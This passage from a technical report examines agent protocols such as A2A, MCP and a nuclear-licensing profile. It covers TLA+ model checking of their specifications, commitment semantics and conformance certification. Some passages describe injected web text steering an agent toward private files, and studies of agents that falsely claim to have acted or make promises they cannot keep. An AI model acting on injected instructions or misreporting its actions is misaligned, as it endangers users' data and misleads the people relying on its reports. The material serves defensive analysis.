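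The protocol's backers publish the adoption figures, and their counts differ. In April 2026, the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) counted more than 150 supporting organisations, while Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026) counted over 100 technology companies. An organisation can support the protocol without using it much. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) reports production use in supply chains, finance and mobile platforms but doesn't give the number of running systems.

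### Profiles that add meaning for one field

Companies in the same field can add to A2A's requirements by writing a profile, a set of extra rules that narrows the general protocol, and listing it as an extension on an agent's card. If the card marks the extension as required, a client has to understand and follow it. The official Go SDK, documented on pkg.go.dev, has a specific error for a client that doesn't declare support, so the missing agreement is visible at once.

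In *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols*, Dave, Grabaskas and colleagues (2026) propose the Regulatory Context Protocol (RCP), a profile for licensing nuclear reactors in the United States. During a review, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission sends the applicant formal requests for additional information. NuScale received about 4,000. RCP would let the regulator's agents and the applicant's agents conduct these exchanges.

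| Element | In A2A | What RCP adds |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Card | Interfaces, capabilities, skills | RCP version, role as applicant or regulator, cases the agent may act on, where to reach a person |
| Permissions | Each builder decides | Read, write, or start a procedure |
| Message | Any parts | A type from a fixed list, such as a formal or informal request, and the regulation concerned |
| Context identifier | Any text | The official number of the case |
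| Authentication required | A credential or approval is missing | A named person must sign before the task can finish |
| Artifact | Any output | A type and a hash, a short code that reveals later changes |

RCP also requires all data to carry one of four confidentiality labels, from public to security-related, and keeps a permanent shared record of every message between the two organisations.

The fixed message types make the force of a message explicit. An informal and a formal request for information might contain the same question about a valve, but the formal one starts a legal deadline. In plain A2A, the receiving agent would have to infer from the wording which kind of request it had received. RCP puts the message type in a separate field, as KQML and FIPA-ACL did with their performatives.

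The signature rule would have stopped the shop's payment, because the task can't reach "completed" until the authorised person signs, no matter how a summary describes the approval. But someone has to decide which actions need a signature, and agents have to label their messages correctly. If an agent labels a formal question as informal, software that relies on the label will let it through. People watching the shared record can step in if they notice the problem.

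If the person refuses to sign, RCP marks the task as "failed", although A2A has a separate state for rejected tasks. A client that automatically retries failed tasks might then resubmit the refused action, unless it also reads the reason RCP attaches.

Dave and colleagues describe typed messages and hashed artifacts as features of A2A itself. Google Cloud's reference requires neither, so a builder who adopts only A2A can't rely on them.

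To design the profile, Dave and colleagues had a language model classify 1,236 documents from the regulator's public files on advanced reactors. Of these, 69% were responses to formal requests, and 95% showed no obstacle such as a wait for the regulator's guidance. The classification supports the choice of message types, but it doesn't show whether two agents would interpret a typed message the same way.

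The researchers also built a working pilot in which agents for both sides go through one cycle of formal request and response about one part of a reactor. They estimate that RCP would cut the cost of a review from $89 million to between $21 million and $44 million, and its length from 42 months to 15. With agents but no shared protocol, they estimate a cost of $54 million to $74 million. These figures are all projections from a reconstructed baseline, and a pilot of one cycle can't confirm savings over a whole review. Because one team built the agents for both sides, the pilot also doesn't show whether two organisations that implemented RCP separately could interpret each other's messages correctly.

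## Checking a protocol specification with formal models

The pilot of the Regulatory Context Protocol took its agents through one cycle of request and response. The protocol's rules permit many other sequences, in which agents retry, cancel or pass work on, and one of these sequences might let a task finish without the required signature. Designers can look for such a sequence before anyone writes the software by describing the protocol as a formal model and having a program check every sequence the rules allow.

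### States, steps and invariants

A model has three main parts. A state records what matters at one moment, such as whether a refund is pending, who has signed, and which agents hold which permissions. Transitions are the permitted steps from one state to the next, each with its own condition. For example, the payment agent may pay only if a signature is on record. An invariant is a rule that must hold in every state the system can reach.

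Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *AgentRFC*, give an invariant for delegation. In plain notation, for any two different agents A and B:

delegated(A, B) ⊆ allowed(A)

The symbol ⊆ means "is a subset of", so A can delegate to B only permissions that A has. Suppose the shop's payment agent may read orders and pay refunds, while its policy agent may only read orders.

| Step | What happens | Does the invariant hold? |
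|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody has delegated anything | Yes |
| 1 | The payment agent lets the policy agent pay refunds during a holiday | Yes, since the payment agent may pay refunds |
| 2 | The policy agent lets an outside bookkeeping agent pay refunds | No, since the policy agent started with permission only to read orders |

At step 2, the policy agent passes on a permission it currently holds. The invariant still fails because allowed(A) contains only the permissions an agent started with, and the policy agent had borrowed this one. A shop that wants to let stand-ins appoint other stand-ins would need a different invariant.

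Zheng and Zhang write their models in TLA+, a specification language, and check them with a program called TLC. TLC begins with the starting state, follows every permitted step from each state it reaches, and tests the invariant each time. If a state breaks the invariant, TLC returns the steps that led there as a counterexample. For the refund, the counterexample would be the three rows of the table.

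The TLA+ model contains no language model. It lets an agent take any step the rules permit, including steps a sensible agent would never choose. So if an invariant holds, it holds whatever the agents do within the model, which no number of trial runs with real agents could prove. A counterexample shows that a failure is possible, but not how often it would happen.

The number of states grows quickly with the number of agents and permissions. Three agents form six ordered pairs, and with two permissions, one agent can delegate any of four sets of permissions to another, so there are 4⁶ = 4,096 possible combinations of delegations alone. With four agents and three permissions, there are 8¹², or almost 69 billion, though the protocol's rules may make many of them unreachable. Model checkers therefore work with a few agents and a limited number of steps, so an invariant that holds for three agents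 may fail for thirty.

A mathematical proof can cover any number of agents, but it takes much more work. *TLAPS-Bench* (2026) describes an environment in which coding agents such as Codex and Claude Code write proofs for TLA+ models. An agent proposes a supporting invariant, tests it with TLC and uses any counterexample to correct it. A separate program then checks whether the finished proof is valid.

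### From a clause to a test

In *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a system called AgentThread to model-check five published protocols: MCP; A2A; the Agent Network Protocol (ANP), which can verify the identity of agents on a network; the Agent Client Protocol, which connects code editors to coding agents; and the Agent Communication Protocol, which had already merged into A2A.

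One of MCP's recommendations shows how AgentThread turns specification text into a test. The specification advised servers to set an expiry on the credentials that clients use to gain access, and to replace those credentials regularly.

1. **Sources.** The researchers collect the specification, schemas, examples and reference software by hand. If these disagree, the specification's wording outranks the schema, the schema outranks the code, and the code outranks the examples. Conflicts that this order can't settle go on record as ambiguities.
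2. **Clauses.** A partly automated program pulls out each clause that affects behaviour or safety. It records where the clause stands, whom it binds, and whether it uses "must", "should" or "may". The advice on credentials is a "should". The program rejects a record if the quoted passage doesn't appear in the source.
3. **Typed records.** AgentThread turns the clauses into records of permitted steps, records of rules to check, and records of who is responsible for each rule. For credentials, the rule is that once a session has closed, its credential must no longer work.
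4. **TLA+ model.** A compiler translates the records into a model. If a clause has two readings, the model contains both, so TLC tries each of them. Every step carries a label that shows whether the protocol permits it, the surroundings cause it (a credential expires, for example) or an attacker takes it.
5. **Counterexample.** TLC checks each invariant in a separate run, because otherwise it would stop at the first failure. Here, the client opens a session and closes it, and the credential still works. The failure needs no attacker.
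6. **Replay.** An adapter, a small program that the researchers write by hand for each protocol, translates the steps into calls to the protocol's real development kit. After each call, it checks the same rule. If the steps can't run on real software, the researchers look in the source code for the missing safeguard and record this as weaker evidence.

Replaying a failure on the real software can correct the model. For example, one of MCP's session checks failed in TLC, but the real software behaved safely because the underlying web connection made up for the gap.

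### Broken rules, missing rules and faulty models

AgentThread's designers wrote most of the invariants themselves, so a failed check doesn't always mean somebody broke a rule. Zheng and colleagues therefore sort failures by what the specification requires and whether the model represents it correctly.

| Why the check failed | Example | What would repair it |
|---|---|---|
| Software breaks a "must" | MCP requires servers to sanitise what tools return, but the development kit passes it on unchanged | Correct the software |
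| Software ignores a "should" | MCP recommends that credentials expire | Follow the advice, or make it a requirement |
| The specification is silent | A2A sets no limit on delegating a permission further | Add a rule |
| The text has two readings | ANP's account of how a session closes is vague | Clarify the text |
| The model is wrong | The model allows a step that the protocol doesn't | Correct the model |

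Zheng and colleagues count only the first kind as a breach of the protocol. A developer who reports A2A's missing limit on delegation as a bug can reasonably expect to be told that the software does what the specification requires. The report could still be a good proposal for the next version of the specification.

Even the breach in the first row is open to dispute. The clause applies to servers, and a development kit is only code for building servers, so its developers might reply that sanitising is the server builder's job. But three of MCP's official example servers also passed on text with embedded instructions unchanged. "Sanitise" also has no precise meaning for a paragraph of ordinary English, which makes the requirement hard to test in general.

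When a specification omits a rule, the result of checking for it is almost certain in advance. If nothing in A2A limits onward delegation and the model includes an agent that delegates without restriction, the invariant must fail. TLC adds a concrete sequence of steps that a developer can replay to see whether the software happens to prevent the problem. Failures that ordinary use can cause without an attacker, such as a credential that remains valid after its session ends, are more surprising.

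### Results for the five protocols

AgentThread applied 11 checks to each protocol, covering matters such as message format, identity, consent and record-keeping.

| Protocol | Failed | Passed | Not applicable or not checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| A2A | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| ANP | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Agent Communication Protocol | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Agent Client Protocol | 6 | 1 | 4 |

These 35 findings concern the specifications. All five protocols failed the checks on credentials, consent, audit records and safe behaviour after an error. The failure counts are a poor way to rank the protocols, because a protocol fails a check whether its specification omits the requirement or breaks it, and some checks don't apply to every protocol.

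The researchers ran 80 implementation tests: 64 on the five development kits, nine on combinations of protocols and seven on the MCP example servers. Some of these tests only inspected source code. By the paper's main count, they confirmed 12 of the 35 findings in software, and the other 23 rest on the specification or the model. Another summary in the paper lists up to eight more as confirmed, for ANP and the Agent Client Protocol, so the true figure may be higher. TLC found only 24 violations in the five protocols on their own, so some findings presumably come from gaps in the specification text and have no counterexample from TLC.

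Zheng and colleagues also recorded who was supposed to enforce each rule. In 18 of the 32 gaps they found, the specification made somebody responsible but the development kit contained nothing to enforce the rule. They found only one security control that a specification assigned and the software enforced, ANP's identity check. (Software did enforce some simpler rules about message format and sessions.)

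*AgentRFC*, the earlier version of this work from March 2026, reported 33 violations and 42 tests. In it, Zheng and Zhang called ANP the least mature protocol in their study, a white paper with minimal message rules. But in the later version, ANP has the strongest built-in mechanisms of the five protocols, including encryption and identity verification, and it passes the check on message format. ANP is unlikely to have changed that much in three months, so the researchers probably worked from different documents. Any clause missing from the collected sources is also missing from the model, and no later step in AgentThread can restore it.

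The results also go out of date quickly. The tests used MCP's November 2025 specification and a version 0.3 development kit for A2A. MCP has since removed sessions, so the rule about closed sessions no longer applies. A model of the new version would need a rule about when a handle, such as the basket identifier described earlier, stops working.

### Two sound components and no rule between them

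Suppose an agent uses two MCP servers, one that fetches web pages and one that converts documents to plain text. Both work correctly, and every message between them and the agent is valid. But the text of a web page enters the agent's context and can influence which document the agent opens next. The first server has no access to what the agent does with the page, and the second has no access to the agent's reason for choosing the document.

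A sensible rule would be that text from the web must not decide which private files the agent opens or sends. Zheng and colleagues, who adapt this pair from a case that the security company Snyk reported, point out that neither server can enforce this rule. The application that runs the agent chooses the tools, the user interface may ask for consent, and MCP makes none of these components responsible for the combination. This is a composition failure, which appears only when individually acceptable components are combined.

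To check a pair of protocols, AgentThread combines the steps of both in one model and adds the bridge, the software that carries information from one to the other. It also lists what the bridge may read, write and pass on, so a counterexample shows which of these permissions made the failure possible. The shop has such a bridge, because its policy agent reads customers' emails through an MCP tool and sends refund tasks over A2A. A customer who has misread an automatic reply might write that the shop has already approved her refund. If the bridge copies her sentence into the task without marking it as hers, the payment agent may treat it as the shop's ruling. MCP covers how the email reached the policy agent and A2A covers how the task reached the payment agent, but neither covers the copying.

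| Protocols joined | Checks | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| MCP and A2A | 9 | 7 |
| MCP and MCP | 7 | 5 |
| MCP and Agent Communication Protocol | 4 | 3 |
| MCP and Agent Client Protocol | 6 | 4 |
| MCP and ANP | 4 | 3 |
| A2A and A2A | 4 | 2 |
| A2A and Agent Communication Protocol | 5 | 3 |
| A2A and ANP | 4 | 3 |

Thirty of the 43 checks failed. Some failed because an intermediary hid where information or authority had come from. Others failed because one protocol required consent where the other didn't, and the bridge silently resolved the difference. The pairs with ANP failed even though ANP verifies identity, because proof of who sent a message doesn't limit what it may contain or what the sender may delegate.

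The researchers chose the checks to match known kinds of attack, so the 70% failure rate doesn't estimate how many deployed systems are unsafe. They designed 12 of the 43 checks as controls to confirm that a bridge didn't create permissions from nothing or hide records. If all 12 controls passed, which the totals allow, 30 of the other 31 checks failed. The earlier version reported failures in 20 of 21 composition checks, so the later version's lower rate may reflect the added controls rather than safer protocols.

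Most of these failures have been shown only in the models. The researchers tested two of the eight pairs with software, MCP with MCP and MCP with the Agent Client Protocol, and most of the tests for the second pair inspected source code without running it. For the other pairs, they had no production bridge to test. They also left out combinations of three protocols because these would have made the models too large and made it harder to tell which bridge caused a failure. The shop joins more than two parts, so the results wouldn't cover it even if every pair passed.

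### Why nobody can check what an agent believes

The invariants so far compare recorded facts, such as permissions and credentials. FIPA-ACL, however, requires the sender of an "inform" message to believe its content. Checking this as an invariant would require a variable in the model for what each agent believes.

*Verifiable Semantics for Agent Communication Languages* (Wooldridge, 1998) asked under what conditions an independent observer could determine whether an agent conforms to such a definition. *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language* (Wooldridge, 1999) treats the condition on the sender as a specification, so checking an agent means proving that its program believes something whenever it asserts it. Even with access to the source code, such a proof needs a precise definition of when a program believes something, and nobody knew how to attribute beliefs and intentions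 of this kind to programs. Wooldridge calls checking a message's form "trivial" by contrast.

*On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication* (2011) gives the example of an old program inside a wrapper that lets it exchange messages as an agent. Nothing defines when the old program believes a statement, so nobody can prove anything about its sincerity. The paper defines belief for agents written in AgentSpeak, a programming language in which beliefs are explicit data. The definition applies only to those agents, and a shop can't require its payments company to use AgentSpeak.

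Asking a language-model agent what it believes does not solve this problem, because the answer is only another message and may be as wrong as the false reports of success in the computer-use tests described earlier. An observer can establish that such a report is false by looking at the result, but cannot establish whether the model believed it. A shop that wants to know whether its customer has her money needs to check only the result.

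Wooldridge's own solution, in 1999, was to replace belief with a kind of knowledge defined by the states of programs. An agent knows a fact if the fact is true in every possible state of the whole system in which the agent's state is the same as it is now. For example, a payment agent might receive the text "Refund issued". If the server sends this text only after the bank has confirmed the payment, the agent knows that the customer has her refund. If the server also sends it when the payment is still in a queue, the agent doesn't know this, even if it sounds confident. What the agent knows therefore depends on the server's rules, which the payments company can change without changing the agent.

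A full check of this kind requires every participant's program, which companies rarely share. It is also impractical for a language model, whose state includes all the text in its context. Wooldridge presented his language as a proof of concept.

### Public commitments

Singh's *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages* rejects belief as the basis of meaning for a similar reason. There is no uniform way to determine the beliefs and intentions of independently built agents. The paper proposes defining a message by the public commitment it creates. Under this definition, a promise to pay means that the sender owes a payment, whatever it privately intends.

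*Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols* (2025) uses a football match to illustrate the public meaning of messages. When the referee says "foul", it counts as a foul, but when a player says it, nothing changes. In the shop, "approved" should likewise release the money when it comes from a manager but not when it comes from the policy agent. A protocol can enforce this by checking who sent the message, regardless of what any agent believes.

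Later researchers gave commitments a fixed structure. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) writes a commitment as six items, ⟨x, y, φ, α, ρ, δ⟩.

| Item | Meaning | In the refund |
|---|---|---|
| x | Debtor, who owes the action | The payment agent |
| y | Creditor, to whom it owes the action | The policy agent |
| φ | Condition that makes the action due | A manager has signed |
| α | The action | Pay the customer 480 dollars |
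| ρ | What releases the debtor | The shop withdraws the claim |
| δ | Time limit | Three days |

An outsider can determine whether the payment agent kept this commitment from the messages, the manager's sign-off and the bank's records. All three can also be variables in a formal model, so TLC could search for a sequence in which a payment happens without a signature. Commitments also leave the order of events open where it doesn't matter. According to *The Civilization Framework* (2026), work that followed Singh defined whole protocols by the commitments agents hold instead of by a fixed order of messages. Under such a protocol, the manager could sign before or after the policy agent's ruling, as long as the signature comes before the payment.

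When agents write prose, somebody still has to decide which sentences create a commitment. "I will pay by Friday" plainly does, but the payments company's "We'll look into this refund" is less clear. An agent could write prose and record its commitments separately, as the shop's typed ruling does, but it can still record the wrong commitment.

Tang and colleagues built a checker for promises that agents make in prose. A model extracts the promises from a reply, and fixed rules then compare each promise with what the agent's tools can do. If an agent with no scheduler writes "I'll remind you tomorrow", it has made an empty commitment, because it won't run again until the user sends another message. The check doesn't depend on the agent's beliefs.

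Four small open-weight models and GPT-6.1 Sol received 293 requests, such as reminders and callbacks. When the agents had no tools and no information about their own limits, 45.9% of the small models' replies failed by making promises the agents couldn't keep or falsely claiming to have acted. GPT-6.1 Sol's failure rate was lower, at 4.4%, mainly because it declined or asked questions more often. Without tools, a short statement of the agents' limits cut the small models' failures nearly in half. When the agents had a scheduler, the statement didn't help, and every model sometimes promised an action without calling the tool needed to carry it out.

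The checker agreed only moderately with human labels (kappa 0.70) and tended to flag too much. GPT-6.1 Sol also judged its own replies, a weakness the researchers acknowledge. The study examined promises made to users, but a policy agent that writes "a manager will sign by Friday" is in a similar position. Under commitment semantics, one agent can't bind another party on its own. Unless the policy agent has a way to ask the manager, its sentence commits nobody, and the shop still has an unassigned duty.

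### What current protocols check

*A Comparative Study of MCP and A2A for Inter-Agent Coordination* (2026) reports that many modern approaches define meaning through publicly observable states, such as commitments created or fulfilled. A2A's task states partly do this, since both sides can see that a task is "rejected" or "input required". The state "completed" is weaker evidence because it relies solely on the server's report. In their survey, Yuan and colleagues rate support for verifying meaning as partial in A2A and absent in MCP.

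Several research systems add such checks. *G2CP* (2026) replaces the sentences agents send each other with operations on a graph of facts, and claims to keep the guarantees of public commitments. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) checks the content of negotiations over A2A while the agents are running. This takes less work than a full model and catches bad messages as they occur, but it can't show beforehand that the rules allow no bad messages. *TraceFix* (2026) uses TLA+ counterexamples to repair the rules a team of agents follows to coordinate.

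Gaudou, Herzig and Longin tried to reconcile belief with public meaning. In their logic, information is "grounded" when the whole group has publicly expressed and established it, so it counts as a kind of group belief without anyone inspecting an agent's internal state. For the refund, this would mean recording that the payment agent has confirmed the missing signature. Confirmation alone wouldn't have been enough in the vendor case, where the agent acknowledged that an approval was missing and asked to send the summary anyway. If the agent had committed not to send it without approval, the request would at least have been a visible breach.

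Commitments also leave open who is responsible for the agent. If the payment agent misses its deadline, the records show which agent broke the commitment, but that agent has no money of its own to compensate the customer. *The Civilization Framework* points out that even in the most developed of these systems, the commitments are between agents. The shop would need a separate agreement with the payments company.

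## Conformance tests and certification

Model checking examines the rules of a protocol. A conformance suite is a set of automated tests, derived from the specification, that check whether a particular program follows those rules. MCP and A2A both have one. With certification, a named body also vouches for the result.

### How a conformance suite works

The suite tests a server by connecting as a client, sending prepared requests and comparing the replies with the specification. It tests a client by starting a small server, launching the client with that server's address and recording what the client sends. Both kinds of test follow a script and use no language model, so repeating a test should give the same result.

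For example, to test MCP's rule about mismatched headers, the scripted client can send a request whose header names a search tool but whose body calls a refund tool. The server passes if it rejects the request and fails if it runs either tool.

Specifications grade their rules with the words MUST, SHOULD and MAY. The Model Context Protocol project treats them differently in its tests:

| Word | Example from MCP | In the tests |
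|---|---|---|
| MUST | A server rejects a request whose headers and body disagree | A breach counts as a failure |
| SHOULD | A client identifies itself in each request | A breach produces a warning |
| MAY | A client asks for a server's capabilities in advance | No test needed |

Clients are more awkward to test than servers, because a tester can send requests to a server but has to get a client to start acting. According to Model Context Protocol's *MCP Conformance Test Framework*, the suite gives the client the name of a scenario, and the developers write a test client that carries out the right actions for each one.

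Conformance tests are usually run on demonstration programs. *SDKs Tiering System* (Harper and Weinberger, 2025) asked the developers of each software development kit (SDK), the ready-made code for building clients and servers, to write an example server with a fixed set of tools. One tool, say_hello, returns a line of text, and another logs three events in order. The scripted client then calls each tool. This shows whether the SDK handles the protocol correctly, but it doesn't test the shop's payment server, which uses the same SDK with its own tools and may have its own mistakes.

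Developers can also give the suite a list of tests they expect to fail. An automatic build then fails only if an unlisted test fails or a listed one passes. This catches new errors without holding up work because of known ones, but anyone who sees a successful build has to check the list to learn what the software still gets wrong.

### MCP's suite and the SDK tiers

In the talk *One Spec, Ten SDKs, Zero Excuses*, Carleton (2026), the Anthropic engineer who drives MCP's conformance work, says the conformance suite is meant to make a client built with the Python SDK behave like one built with the TypeScript, C# or Go SDK. Some of the suite's scenarios simulate attacks.

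The Model Context Protocol project also uses conformance test results to sort its official SDKs into three tiers. Harper and Weinberger proposed the tiers because developers had no standard way to learn which features each SDK supported or how quickly its maintainers fixed bugs. They hoped to assign the first tiers in November 2025. According to *SDK Tiering System*, the tests became available on 23 January 2026, and the project scheduled the tiers for publication on 23 February.

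| Requirement | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformance tests passed | 100% | 80% | No minimum |
| New protocol features | Before the new version's release | Within 6 months | No commitment |
| First response to bug reports | 2 business days | A month | No requirement |
| Repair of critical bugs | 7 days | Two weeks | No requirement |
| Stable release | Required | At least one | Not required |
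| Official SDKs | C#, Go, Python, Ruby, TypeScript | Java, Rust | Kotlin, PHP, Swift |

The last row starts from an earlier edition of Model Context Protocol's *SDKs*, which put Ruby in Tier 3. Model Context Protocol (2026) has since announced that the Ruby SDK moved to Tier 1, with a 100% pass rate on both specification versions that count towards its score.

According to Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tiers*, the percentages leave out pending tests, tests whose correctness is disputed, tests of experimental features, and tests of older versions that the SDK doesn't claim to support. No tier requires extensions such as the one for long-running tasks. An SDK that scores 100% may therefore lack a feature that the shop needs.

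In an audit dated 19 August 2026, the PHP SDK passed all 67 server tests but only 10 of the 50 client tests, according to Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tier Target (SEP-1730)*. Of the 40 failures, 38 concerned OAuth, a standard way for a client to get permission to use a protected server. The combined pass rate is 77 of 117, or 66%, which is far from the rate for either set. These results are a serious concern for developers whose PHP clients must log in to someone else's server, but not much of one for developers writing servers. The SDK's developers had listed all the OAuth failures in advance, so their automatic builds could succeed while the SDK stayed in Tier 3.

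The 80% threshold also weights every test equally. With 50 client tests, an SDK could fail any ten and still meet that part of the Tier 2 standard, even if all ten concerned security.

The Model Context Protocol project may move a Tier 1 SDK to Tier 2 if its latest stable release fails any conformance test continuously for four weeks, and may move a Tier 2 SDK to Tier 3 if it fails more than 20% of the tests for that long. According to its charter on the Model Context Protocol site, the SDK Working Group makes these decisions, and its members are the maintainers of the official SDKs. They know the software well and have to record their reasons, but they are judging their own and each other's work.

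### Tests before a rule becomes final

A conformance score means little if the tests lag behind the specification, because an SDK could pass every test while lacking a major new feature. Until 2026, MCP's developers often had only the English text of a new rule to work from. Tests added later sometimes showed that two supposedly compliant SDKs behaved differently.

A proposal known as SEP-2484, which the project has since adopted, addresses this. (SEP stands for Specification Enhancement Proposal, the form in which people suggest changes to MCP.) It applies to changes with observable behaviour, meaning behaviour that the program at the other end can detect, for example from a message, an error code or a closed connection. After the maintainers accept such a change, three things must happen before it becomes final:

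1. Somebody adds a test scenario for the change to the suite.
2. A traceability file lists every MUST, MUST NOT, SHOULD and SHOULD NOT in the proposal and gives either the matching test or the reason there isn't one.
3. The scenario passes on the proposal's reference implementation, a working example of the change.

The project already required a reference implementation, but that only proves that somebody can build the feature under one reading of the specification. Model Context Protocol gives the example of a maintainer working in Rust, who learns little about whether her own code is correct from a TypeScript implementation and much more from a test she can run on it.

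The traceability file makes gaps visible. If a proposal has ten MUSTs and eight exclusions, either the change is hard to test or the author stopped early, and a reviewer can ask which. The proposal's shepherd checks that the file is complete but doesn't have to review the test code, because other maintainers do that. A complete file doesn't show how thorough each test is, since one request may be enough to fill a row.

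Conformance tests can still miss ambiguities when one person writes the proposal, the test and the reference implementation, which the rules allow and in part encourage. That person will probably interpret an ambiguous passage the same way in all three, so the test will pass. The ambiguity becomes apparent only when another team interprets the passage differently and fails the test. Under the project's procedure, the specification then takes precedence over the test, and a disputed test doesn't count towards any tier until the dispute is resolved.

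The rule is not retroactive, so it guarantees nothing about older parts of the specification. SDKs also may not be ready when a change becomes final, since Model Context Protocol's *SEP Guidelines* don't require SDK support at that point. For example, the Model Context Protocol blog reported that the Rust SDK's support for the July 2026 version was still in beta on release day. The tests lagged somewhat too, with scenarios for the July version available only in alpha releases of the suite, according to the documentation of Plain, a web framework that includes an MCP server.

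### A2A's Technology Compatibility Kit

A2A's counterpart is the Technology Compatibility Kit, which tests a running server. A2A Project's *A2A Protocol Technology Compatibility Kit (TCK)* describes an edition for version 0.3 that separates mandatory from optional requirements and uses the server's Agent Card to decide which tests to run. If the payments company's card offers streamed updates but not push notifications, the kit can test the streamed updates without marking the server down for lacking push notifications.

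This is a sensible way to treat optional features, but two servers can be certified after passing different tests, so a buyer needs to see the card as well as the result. The kit also can't use the card to test a skill such as "Pays refunds to customers of online shops", because the protocol doesn't define what a refund is.

The kit's run instructions, reproduced on SkillsMP, recommend running the MUST-level tests first and fixing any failures before running the rest. A developer can test one binding at a time, such as JSON-RPC or gRPC. The test report gives a status for each requirement and each binding. If only the gRPC version mishandled cancelled tasks, that would be much harder to see from an overall pass rate.

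The official kit is mainly for people who write SDKs. UltraSkye's *a2a-compliance* is a separate tool for companies that run agents. It adds web security checks and compares each result with an earlier one. Operators need these features because a correct SDK can still run behind a badly configured web server.

In May 2026, the project also started an Integration Test Kit (A2A Project, *ITK*, 2026) to check whether different SDKs and versions work with each other. Testing each one against a scripted partner can't fully establish this, because a version 0.3 client and a version 1.0 server can each follow their own specification and still fail together. This happened when the server's address moved to another part of the Agent Card.

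Testing implementations against each other takes more work than testing each one against a scripted partner. If ten SDKs each support two versions, there are 20 implementations. Testing each one as a client and as a server against a scripted partner takes 40 runs of the suite, while testing every client with every server takes 20 × 20 = 400. A project can reduce that number by testing only the pairs people use most, but it then has to publish which pairs it left out.

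### A valid exchange that misleads

Suppose the intake agent mistakenly records the coffee machine claim as 180 dollars, and a manager signs it on Monday morning. On Tuesday, the policy agent notices the mistake and corrects the amount to 480. Before it pays, the payment agent asks the shop's MCP server whether claim 118 has a manager's approval. The server's tool returns this:

```json
{"claim": "118", "approved": true,
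 "approved_at": "2026-11-16T09:12:00Z"}
```

The payment agent sends 480 dollars. Nobody approved that sum.

Every part of this exchange could pass a conformance test. The request has the right headers, and they match the body. The reply carries the request's number, the result fits the tool's output schema, and the date is in a valid format. The server's answer is also true, since a manager did approve claim 118. But the reply omits the approved amount, and the payment agent assumes the approval covers the current amount.

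MCP's suite couldn't catch this, because the shop defines "approved" and the specification doesn't. The shop could add the approved amount to the reply, have its payment software compare the two amounts, and write a test in which they differ. That test would check the shop's refund rules rather than conformance to MCP.

A more careful payment agent might have noticed the date and checked whether anyone had changed the claim since. So a test of this interface has to include agents, whose behavior can vary from run to run.

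### What a test of meaning would need

A semantic conformance test would measure how often agents using the interface reach the right result. It would need reference tasks with known answers and several models on each side of the exchange, and it would have to report the failure rate with a confidence interval.

In some reference tasks, the right action should be to do nothing. If every refund in the test is valid, an agent that always pays gets a perfect score. The shop would want to test claims with a missing signature, an approval for an earlier amount, two matching orders, or a customer who has withdrawn her complaint. It should score the bank's records and the handoff separately, since a payment can be correct even when the handoff is damaged.

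A conformance test needs several models because a format may work only with the model its designers used. Three senders and three receivers, for example, make nine pairs. As in the substitution test, failures with only one receiver point to that model, and failures in all nine pairs point to the message format. A control that gives the receiver all the facts without a handoff would show which tasks it can't do even with complete information.

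The number of runs then determines how much a good result proves. Suppose the agents handle 300 refunds without a failure. The true failure rate p could still be above zero, because a rare failure may simply not have occurred. If the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The highest rate that remains plausible at the 95% level is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

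(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

After 300 test runs without a failure, the shop can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean runs. If the shop pays 20,000 refunds a year, a 1% rate would mean 200 wrong ones, so 300 clean runs may be far too few. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 runs without a failure. A single failure in 300 runs raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

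If the shop spreads 300 runs over nine pairs of models, each pair gets about 33, and 33 clean runs only show that the pair's failure rate is below about 8.7%. Showing that every pair's rate is below 1% takes 300 clean runs per pair, or 2,700 in total.

Repeating the same tasks can make a result look stronger than it is. A tester might run 30 tasks ten times each and report 300 runs, but if each task always turns out the same way, she has only 30 observations. If none of them fail, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 9.5%. That limit applies only to tasks like those in the test, so it doesn't cover kinds of claims that were left out, and it may change when either company replaces its model.

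Reference tasks are harder to write for a general protocol than for a refund interface, because a general protocol is meant to carry refunds, travel bookings and medical records alike. Profiles such as the Regulatory Context Protocol suit these tests better. Testers could check, for example, whether agents from several developers treat the protocol's formal requests as the start of a legal deadline.

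### What a certificate covers

Certification is a formal statement by a named body that something has passed stated tests. For agent protocols, what is certified can vary widely.

| What is certified | What the certificate could support | What would make it out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The rules contain no known path to certain failures | A new version of the rules |
| Implementation | This SDK follows a given version | A new release of the SDK or a new protocol version |
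| Deployment | This system handled a set of tasks with a given failure rate | A change of model, instructions, tools or partner |
| Person | This developer knows the protocol | New versions that she hasn't studied |

The Linux Foundation's MCPA credential certifies people and may help a company choose a developer, but a certified developer can still build a server that fails the conformance suite.

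MCP's tiers are the closest of these schemes to software certification, with published tests, a named group that decides on tiers, and a procedure for demotion. However, they cover only the project's official SDKs. Anyone else can run the test suite and report a percentage, and no one has to check it.

A self-reported result can still be useful if others can repeat it. *Conformance evidence*, a record that accompanies a third-party MCP package, names the exact copy of the test suite, with its checksum, and lists the protocol versions tested, the commands and the date (26 August 2026). It also records that the developers supplied no list of expected failures. A claim of "100% compliant" alone gives none of these details. Harper and Weinberger similarly rejected a plain list of supported versions, because an SDK might support all of a version except OAuth.

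Bluetooth has a mature certification scheme. The Bluetooth Special Interest Group, the trade association that owns the specifications and the trademark, requires manufacturers to qualify a product before selling it under the Bluetooth name. The manufacturer declares which features the product supports, and this declaration determines which tests apply, much as an Agent Card does in A2A's kit. Recognised test laboratories run some of the tests, and the manufacturer can run others. A company that uses a qualified component unchanged in a new product usually doesn't have to repeat the tests. The association also withdraws old versions of the specification, and manufacturers can't use withdrawn versions to qualify new products.

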